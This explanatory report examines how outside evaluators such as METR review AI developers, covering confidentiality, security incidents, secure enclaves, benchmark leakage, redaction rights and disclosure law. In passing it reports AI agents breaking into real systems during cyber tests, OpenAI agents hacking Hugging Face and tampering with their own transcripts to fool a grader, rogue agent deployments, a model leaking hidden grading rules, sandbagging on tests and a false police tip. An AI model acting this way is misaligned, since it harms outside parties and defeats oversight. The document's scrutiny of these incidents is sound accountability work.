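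METR reviewed Anthropic's argument and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. It criticised the sample size, the question wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. The survey also asked people to judge how useful a model was, which METR's developers had got badly wrong in 2025. METR added that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it automated the whole job, and that this acceleration could also be dangerous.

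If 16 randomly chosen staff all sincerely answered no, up to 17% of all staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. With 15, the figure is 18%. Asking more people would narrow this range, but would not help if most of them misjudged the model in the same way.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's original evidence. METR recommended a larger, better-worded survey and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

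### Expertise and dependence

Specialist firms know things that developers and small institutes would take years to learn. Irregular's founders, whose company was then called Pattern Labs, helped write *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a set of best practices for dangerous capability evaluations. The incidents came to light sixteen months later. Skill at designing a realistic attack scenario evidently doesn't guarantee skill at containing one, so customers have to check for both.

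Commercial dependence is harder to check. A firm that earns much of its income from a few AI companies has reason to accept a 48-hour deadline when asking for a week would be safer, and to avoid results that annoy a customer. Nothing published shows that Irregular softened a result, but the incentive exists, and a supplier would find it hard to replace a customer that left because there are so few large developers.

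Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators need expertise and independence, meaning no equity in the developer and no financial dependence on it. It names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators Anthropic works with. A larger firm such as Accenture could withstand losing one AI customer better than a start-up could, though it may know less about how evaluations go wrong.

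Nonprofits have this problem too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many evaluators share funders, board members and former employers with one another and with the industry. For instance, the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties are a reason to give less weight to agreement among evaluators, since people with similar backgrounds may overlook the same things. They don't show that a particular finding is wrong, and an evaluator can work closely with a developer and still reject its argument, as METR did in its review of the staff survey.

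A developer could keep most of the benefit of specialist firms by having one firm build the environment and a different organisation confirm that it is closed and that its tasks can be solved. Irregular's customers had largely left both jobs to Irregular. More organisations have the expertise to check an environment than to build one, and checking would take hours or days instead of months. For the riskiest cyber tests, that extra work is small compared with the harm of another break-in.

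## Protecting confidential information

Asking another organisation to check a test means telling more people what the test contains and which model it is for. Evaluators have to weigh the benefit of each extra check against the risk of a leak. The harm from a leak depends on what information gets out.

### What developers and evaluators keep secret

Developers want to hide unreleased models, release dates, and their methods for designing and training models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that better methods let a company get more capability from the same computing power, so rivals would gain from learning them. After a leak, the developer may give the evaluator less access to the next model, or none, even though the leak doesn't change the score of the current test.

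Evaluators want to hide their questions, answers and scoring methods because a model trained on them may repeat memorised answers and score too high. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility that a developer who knows the test's tasks could train a model to underperform on them. This would be worse for a dangerous capability evaluation because it would make a dangerous model look safe.

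An evaluation's questions, transcripts or report can contain hazardous content, such as laboratory details, working attack methods and ways around a model's safeguards. A leak would mainly endanger the public, but it could also distort later uplift studies. If a dangerous protocol that people could previously get only from a model appeared online, the control group could find it too, and the measured uplift would fall even though the danger had grown.

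Bucknall and colleagues say a mutual privacy problem exists when the developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to hide. In their notation, what the developer wants to hide (*P*<sub>M</sub>) overlaps with what the evaluator needs from the developer (*R*<sub>E</sub>), and what the evaluator wants to hide (*P*<sub>E</sub>) overlaps with what the developer needs from the evaluator (*R*<sub>M</sub>).

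METR faced a similar conflict with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because METR could read the model's reasoning only through a channel that let OpenAI keep copies of METR's test material. Bucknall and colleagues also give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. OpenAI's o3 took only the benchmark's "semi-private" test, because running the fully secret one through OpenAI's servers would have exposed it. Bucknall and colleagues argue that work on evaluator access has concentrated on protecting developers and rarely considers what evaluators need to protect.

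### METR's confidentiality system

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from information that is public to information that only a small group can see. The names of documents and chat channels start with the level, so staff don't have to remember it. METR eventually publishes much of its work on tasks and methods, and more of its staff can see this work than can see information about unreleased models.

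When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". METR then makes a secret copy of its agent and analysis code for that evaluation. Only the researchers working on the evaluation can open the copy, send prompts to the model or read its transcripts.

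New METR staff practise answering awkward questions from a colleague in one-to-one training. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry that appears on a screen outside a meeting room, or a forecast on a public prediction market that may reveal inside knowledge. Even saying that METR doesn't have access to a model leaks information, because if staff deny access whenever they lack it, a refusal to comment implies that they have it. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews what went wrong.

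METR's rules also limit what staff can say about AI in general. Outside official communications, they should avoid saying, for example, that no company is close to a particular capability. Such a statement could reveal confidential information, because staff may have seen unreleased models. As a result, some of the people best placed to correct a public misunderstanding have to stay quiet.

In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (December 2025), the outside auditor Insight Assurance gives its opinion that METR's security controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. The audit examined the design of the controls on that date and did not test whether they worked over time. It covered METR's main evaluation platform but not developers' sandboxes or non-production accounts.

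### METR's two security incidents

In March 2026, someone stole a METR API key from a researcher's personal cloud machine, which was probably outside the audit's scope. The researcher was running AI agents there behind a login page. A flaw in the AI-written application silently switched off the login, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. The thief got the key from an agent and used it for three weeks.

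The credits would have cost about $600,000, or $29,000 a day, but the developer had given them to METR for free. Each week's use would have cost about as much as running 71 cyber tasks 300 times each, so it could easily be mistaken for ordinary work at an organisation that runs large evaluations.

METR gives several reasons why it didn't notice sooner. Its staff were accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages, especially when testing unreleased models. Many of these messages were false alarms, so they no longer stood out. METR's dashboard also didn't show all users when the developer was rejecting excess requests. Since METR wasn't paying, it received no bill, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

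The damage was limited because the researcher had no access to sensitive information and the key worked only with public models. With a key to a model without safeguards, the thief could have gotten help with cyberattacks or other crimes.

The other incident began in early May, when METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a flaw in its public website for viewing transcripts. Someone who found the flaw could have read a database of unpublished evaluation data. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly put some sensitive model outputs in it.

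An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it to METR, which took the service offline and paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. METR had also taken the service offline when it first learned of the attack, but had restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

METR also shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. This was sensible, but responding to a security incident can use up an evaluator's testing time. A three-day shutdown would take almost a third of a ten-day access window, even if nobody stole anything.

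METR has since moved its public services to a separate environment, so that a mistake in one of them can't expose internal data. Researchers now need a security review before they put an application online. METR also hired a security lead, improved its monitoring and added spending alerts to keys where it could.

Alerts on total spending may miss a stolen API key when legitimate use varies widely. Giving each evaluation its own key, with a limit based on its planned token budget, would make use beyond the plan stand out even in a busy week. Developers would have to provide keys that support such limits.

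### AISI's search of its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week search for security mistakes in AISI's research platform. Staff used AI models to examine a test copy with the same defences as the real platform but no real data. They assumed an attacker would already have an ordinary researcher's access.

The models found several serious faults, which AISI has fixed. One let an ordinary user impersonate others and reach their data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this fault, because exploiting it took five steps. A fault like this could let someone not on a project's list of approved staff read its files.

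One model found this route using less than £150 in tokens, and the whole exercise used less than £1,000 worth. Staff time cost more. When AISI had models review the platform's source code, they quickly produced many reports of serious problems, but experienced engineers had to work out which ones mattered. Many were exaggerated or described problems AISI had already dealt with elsewhere. Letting an agent probe the platform, or having a security researcher guide the model, took longer to set up but gave more useful results.

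AISI also found that its basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while its more advanced system caught some. An evaluator with only the basic system might not notice an intruder or an agent that had left its sandbox.

A model under test can also discover confidential information, as an agent did when it identified AISI by name from inside a sandbox. If the model runs on the developer's servers, everything it reads in the sandbox passes through those servers, so an internal document left in the sandbox by mistake could reach the developer even if the agent never escaped.

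### RUSI's risk matrix

Developers often cite security when they limit access, but the risks vary with what the evaluator can do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out these differences in a matrix. Hurel and colleagues wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with Google's support and advice from 39 experts.

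The matrix lists types of access and rates how much each contributes to particular risks. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes indirectly or only a little. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where the paper gives no rating.

| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that continues too long |
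|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| The model's internals, to read | High | Medium | High | Medium | — |
| The model's internals, to change | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | — | Medium | High | Medium | — |
| The computers running the model | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate changing a model's internals as the riskiest type of access overall. They rate questioning the model and seeing evaluation data among the least risky. METR's incidents involved these two lower-risk types, which supports the paper's advice to protect every type of access.

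The ratings are expert judgements about how access contributes to harm. They don't estimate how likely a leak is or how much damage it would do, so a developer can't use a "high" rating alone to show that access is too dangerous. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want to refine them with data from real incidents.

The paper recommends controls for each risk, such as credentials that expire automatically, security training and a duty to report incidents. Some of its other controls could expose the test, because the developer would log sessions and review patterns in the questions to detect attempts to copy the model. The paper's matrix has no category for test questions reaching the developer, so it is more useful for protecting the model than the evaluation.

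### Testing without disclosure

A secure enclave could protect both sides' secrets by running the model and the test on a computer whose contents neither side can read. The process has four main steps:

1. The enclave starts with software that both sides have agreed on, and the chip encrypts everything in its memory.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software. Each side checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
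3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends out the agreed results and shuts down.

If either side also wants to hide parts of its code, the enclave can restrict those parts to a list of approved operations that can't send data out.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a secure enclave with staff from AISI and Anthropic. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds for moving data and computing. People spent the rest of the time reviewing and approving what the enclave would do.

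The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The questions covered weapons and cyberattacks, among other subjects. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the PySyft software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or answers.

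The pilot protected the questions better than an ordinary API would have, but AVERI still had to trust Google. An enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together to break it. Here, Google owned the model, provided the cloud and ran the services that verified the enclave. AVERI also accepted that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code. A cloud provider with no stake in the model would be easier to trust as the host.

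The test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many chips, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to those models. They expect the computing overhead to be below 5% and consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacles.

Long agent tasks would be harder to run in a protected environment than question sets. A cyber range, for example, has many machines, which would have to either fit inside the environment or connect to it without leaking data. Hiding the questions from the developer also creates a safety risk when the evaluator is using a helpful-only model, because the developer can't notice if someone is misusing the model.

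Enclaves could also help readers check whether a developer tested the same model it released. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that publishes a signed record linking a result to the exact model and test that produced it. But the system works only with smaller, compressed versions of models, so someone still has to show that the compressed version behaves like the full one.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists other tools. Secure multi-party computation lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. In March 2026, CAISI agreed with OpenMined to research private evaluation methods, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

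### What happens to published questions

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include published tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks in four open-weight models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and the model wrote it out in full, along with its answer.

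Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake. It also reproduced 35% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA.

When the researchers marked every answer to a leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is probably too harsh in one way, because ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. It may be too lenient in another, because a model can benefit from a question in its training data without being able to recite it.

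Hidden scoring rules can leak too. One task in Terminal-Bench is to write four-part music, but the instructions don't include the highest and lowest notes allowed for each voice. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden grader checks. While working normally, the model stated possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge identified these cases, so some may be lucky guesses.

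These benchmarks are all public, and none of them measures dangerous capabilities directly. The results are strong evidence that evaluators shouldn't rely on published questions for long, but they don't show that developers train on the private tests evaluators send through the developers' APIs.

A model can also find a published test while taking it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal which benchmark a question comes from, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain the answer. Even a page without the answer can help the model by narrowing its search. Evaluators who give a model internet access have another reason to keep their questions private, even if the model finished training before the test existed.

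### What secrecy costs

Restricting access to transcripts leaves fewer people to notice mistakes in an evaluation. METR had about 30 staff at the time of its audit, and only those working on an evaluation can read its transcripts. If each reader independently had a 20% chance of noticing a particular fault, three readers would have a 49% chance of catching it, and ten would have an 89% chance. METR hasn't published any measurement of how many mistakes its restrictions cause it to miss. It reduces the problem by letting more colleagues see its tasks and methods, so they can look for faults before METR receives a model, but some faults are visible only in transcripts.

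Outsiders who can't see an evaluation's tasks can't check whether each one has a solution or whether the grader accepts wrong answers. They also can't repeat the test on another model. Publishing the tasks wouldn't guarantee that they could repeat the original evaluation, because the developer may have withdrawn the model. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that outside evaluators keep access to a model after newer versions replace it.

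Private tests can also hide conflicts of interest. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that companies that write private tests may do business with the developers whose models they assess. If such a company sells training data, its experts may prefer answers from models trained on that data. Readers would struggle to detect this bias without seeing the questions and grading.

### What to publish and what to withhold

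The case for secrecy is strongest for hazardous details and for the answers to tests still in use. Nobody can withdraw a dangerous protocol once it is online, and evaluators may need months to replace a good set of tasks if the answers leak. A developer that expects leaks will also share less, which would make evaluations worse.

An evaluator can publish the number of tasks, the token budget, the scoring rules and a few harmless examples without giving away the test. Readers can't interpret a score without knowing how the evaluator calculated it, although publishing the scoring method carries a real risk. Bucknall and colleagues warn that developers may tailor their models to it. General rules, such as how cheating affects the score, reveal much less than the checks for a particular task.

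Evaluators could also publish harmless tasks after replacing them. Outsiders could then look for faults in past results, though the published tasks would no longer be useful for testing new models. For tasks too dangerous to publish, a second evaluator could check the questions, grading and transcripts under the same confidentiality rules. This would create another possible source of leaks, but a few carefully chosen reviewers would add much less risk than publication and could catch mistakes the original team missed.

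## Who controls publication, and when

After an evaluator decides what it can safely publish, the developer usually has a say too, because the contract that grants access also covers the report. Contracts differ in whether the developer can block a report, what it can remove, and whether the evaluator may tell readers that something was left out.

### Nondisclosure agreements, approval and redaction

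An evaluator that signs a nondisclosure agreement promises not to reveal what it learns in confidence. Anthropic says it keeps some of its safety work secret because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental leaks.

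Such an agreement can restrict conclusions as well as facts. For example, an evaluator's own tests might put a model well below a danger threshold, while a confidential result from the developer puts it much closer. If the evaluator changes its conclusion because of that result, it may need the developer's permission to publish the new one. Sharing more confidential evidence therefore makes the evaluator's judgement better informed, but also lets the developer block more of that judgement from publication.

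A developer with a right of approval can block publication of the whole report. A developer with a right of redaction can remove particular passages but can't block the rest. A developer that gets only a courtesy draft can comment on the report but can't change it.

Many redactions are minor. According to Sato, a member of METR's staff, METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of this affected METR's conclusions.

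An outside evaluator can also check what a developer removes from its reports. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's redactions to a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It found that the redactions were marked accurately and that Anthropic's public reasons justified them on balance. For the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version left out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Readers still couldn't see the missing passages, but they no longer had to rely only on Anthropic's word that the redactions were reasonable.

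### Three sets of terms

METR published three reports between May and August 2026 under quite different terms.

| | Frontier Risk Report | GPT-5.6 Sol post | Hugging Face report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 19 May | 26 June | 26 August |
| Subject | AI agents used inside four companies | One model before release | One incident at OpenAI |
| Company's control | Could redact its own non-public information, but had no right to approve the report | OpenAI had to approve the post | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
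| Access to models | Each company's most capable internal models | Final and helpful-only versions | None to the main model involved |

OpenAI had the most control over the GPT-5.6 Sol post, which its communications and legal staff had to approve. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would check for confidential information and leave METR's judgements about risk alone. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

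This restriction covered much of the important evidence. METR didn't trust its own time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. If confidential scores had suggested otherwise, OpenAI could have stopped METR from telling the public.

The companies had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report itself and sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. METR concluded that the agents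 could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

METR is open about the weaknesses of this arrangement. It mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It had a fairly high threshold for contesting redactions, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

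The companies could also leave unannounced at any point before they approved the release of their information. Suppose five companies join an assessment, and the only one with alarming results leaves. The public report could be accurate about the remaining four, but readers would see no alarming cases instead of one in five. Nothing suggests that this happened here. Naming the participants at the start would be a simple way to make any departure visible.

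### The limits on the Hugging Face inquiry

METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, a day after publishing its proposals for investigating such incidents. The agreement was much narrower than the proposals. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

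Wijk and colleagues set out to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.

OpenAI has said that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training as early as May, and that they continued to compromise the company's infrastructure after 13 July. Both were outside the report's scope, as were how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The report therefore explains one attack in detail, but readers can't tell from it how typical that attack was.

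The investigators couldn't run the main model, an internal prototype that produced about 90% of the transcripts in the largest set they received. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out replay experiments like those that later changed Anthropic's account of its own incidents.

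OpenAI also chose the data. At first it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will make the agents as a group look more involved in the attack than they were. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The inquiry grew from two days to six, and the investigators revised their report substantially. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the improvement depended on its willingness to extend the inquiry.

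OpenAI's right to redact affected the evidence more than the findings. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after OpenAI's feedback. Changes in emphasis and tone can affect how serious an incident seems without changing any facts, and readers can't compare the drafts.

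OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside report. The two reports don't independently confirm the same facts, because the investigators relied on OpenAI's data, OpenAI drew on their findings, and their remit didn't include checking the claims in OpenAI's report.

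### Anthropic's terms

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The review, published on 20 October, was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The reviewers expected future work to have different terms.

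The terms were different for two reports that METR published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. One of the reports assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

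So Anthropic did not change the review it could have vetoed but cut the later assessment heavily, probably because METR had seen far more. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. A developer has little to redact when the evaluator had little access, so a report without redactions isn't necessarily more independent.

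METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. An outside researcher who thought the evidence pointed to one end of that range would be unable to argue for it.

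METR's investigation of Anthropic's four cyber incidents has broader access than the inquiry at OpenAI. Anthropic was still planning the investigation on 31 August. The signed agreement it announced on 9 September also gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic says it intends to extend the investigation beyond the initial eight weeks for as long as METR thinks necessary.

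Anthropic's permission for its staff to share confidential information with METR is valuable because an employee who is unsure what a nondisclosure agreement allows will probably say too little. But that permission doesn't by itself allow METR to publish what it learns.

If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on 4 November. There is no sign of a published result. METR's *Updates* lists no findings from the investigation up to 5 November, though the list is incomplete, since it also omits the Hugging Face report.

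### The dispute over independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority there that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

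Gyges was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, so it lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, whom the bank can't remove for writing a critical report. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't give any particular evaluator the power to stay.

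METR concedes much of this. In the GPT-5.6 Sol post, it wrote that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It described the Frontier Risk Report in similar terms. It says it aims to give the public better information and try out methods that a formal system could later use.

Both sides therefore agree that METR can't compel a developer to do anything, but they disagree about whether its work should be called independent. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident has "independent" in its title, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also calls it independent. METR took no payment and wrote its own conclusions, but OpenAI chose the dates and most of the data, agreed to the questions, and could remove evidence. "Outside investigation" would be more accurate, because many readers will take "independent" to mean that the investigators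 also controlled the scope.

METR protects its independence mainly through its funding. It refuses payment from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It also reported commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, which should help with its staff shortage. But METR still has to stay on good terms with companies to get access, and the investigators at OpenAI were aware that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They say this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims.

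Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, has a different answer to the problem of trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible instead of only a verdict. Other companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could join the debate about standards, and readers could judge whether an evaluator had been competent or too friendly. Cotra believes that a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret the incident about as well as the report's writers can, even though the writers didn't publish their prompts or code.

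This is a good standard, and it depends on redaction rights rather than on anyone's social ties. The Hugging Face report comes reasonably close to meeting it. The November assessment of Anthropic doesn't, because readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

METR's record gives some reason for that trust, because it has published criticism of companies that could have restricted its reports. It found that Anthropic's evidence about automated research didn't support the company's conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July. But outsiders can't count the reports that developers have blocked, so the published ones could all be honest and still give too favourable a picture.

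### Reviews that arrive after release

Outside reviews often appear too late to affect the decision they concern.

| Publication | Starting point | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review of Claude Opus 4.6, 12 March | Release on 5 February | 35 days |
| Automated research review of Opus 4.6, 8 May | Release on 5 February | 92 days |
| Frontier Risk Report, 19 May | End of assessment period on 16 March | 64 days |
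| Hugging Face report, 26 August | OpenAI's first disclosure on 21 July | 36 days |
| Automated research review of Anthropic's August report, 5 November | The models Anthropic had on 15 July | 113 days |

The last delay is the most awkward because an early warning threshold is useful only if people learn in time that a model may have crossed it. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would have made in about seven and a half months at the old pace. Anthropic may have known METR's view sooner, but the public and other developers did not.

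Late reviews do have better evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The inference is sound, but it is a poor basis for a release policy because the evidence could only be gathered by exposing the public to the risk. The automated research review also relied on later evidence.

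Another effect of the delay was that Anthropic revised its sabotage report while METR was reviewing it. METR handled this well by publishing separate reviews of the versions from 11 February and 3 March. It recommended that people read the first review, which assesses the report as METR originally received it. If METR had reviewed only the improved version, readers might not have learned about the weaknesses in the evidence Anthropic first offered.

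A short statement at release, followed by a full review, would reduce the delay without rushing the analysis. METR already publishes brief summaries of some of its tests before deployment. Embedded evaluators could raise concerns about risks inside a company as they arise, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators' contract let them publish a warning before the final report.

### Seven days from search to disclosure

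Anthropic reported its cyber incidents much faster. It began searching its transcripts on 23 July 2026, identified three incidents the next day, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published an account on 30 July. Anthropic wrote that the account reflected its current understanding and that it would update any details that changed.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* dates the incident's public disclosure to the follow-up report, 41 days after the first account in July. That account had dated the earliest incidents to April, so it left out about three months of the problem.

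In September, Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's own statements were too weak a basis for such a firm claim. Further experiments had persuaded the company that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

Anthropic also revised a more hopeful claim. In July, it cited the internal research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, because that model was the newest of the three, but it warned against reading much into three incidents. The model usually kept attacking in the replays, and Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

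Despite these errors, Anthropic had good reason not to wait until September. The affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins, so they needed to know at once. Other developers needed to check their own tests, and Irregular warned OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. Waiting six weeks for a better explanation would have left more time for the same fault to cause harm elsewhere.

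Anthropic could have disclosed the facts just as quickly and said less about the cause. By 30 July it knew which models had run, which systems they had reached and what damage it had found. It had no comparable evidence about what the models believed. An early explanation is also more likely to be too reassuring, because the company writing it benefits from that conclusion and nobody outside the company has seen the transcripts.

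Disclosure can't be quick if detection is slow. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But the need for careful analysis can't justify a two-month delay in a case like this, because the police needed only to know that the tip was false, and Anthropic could have told them that as soon as it found the transcript.

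### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to involve any. Because the threshold is based on computing rather than capability, a dangerous model could fall below it if its developer trained it efficiently enough.

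Under SB 53, a developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe and explain each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This resembles what METR negotiated with Anthropic, but the law covers only the developer's own documents and gives an outside evaluator no right to publish.

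Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers only stolen weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

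The break-ins that Claude models carried out against outside organisations during Anthropic's cyber tests probably don't meet that definition, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The false police tip almost certainly doesn't meet it either. The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify, because the agents tampered with their own transcripts, but mainly to fool an automatic grader. Even when an incident qualifies, the report goes to the state, not the public.

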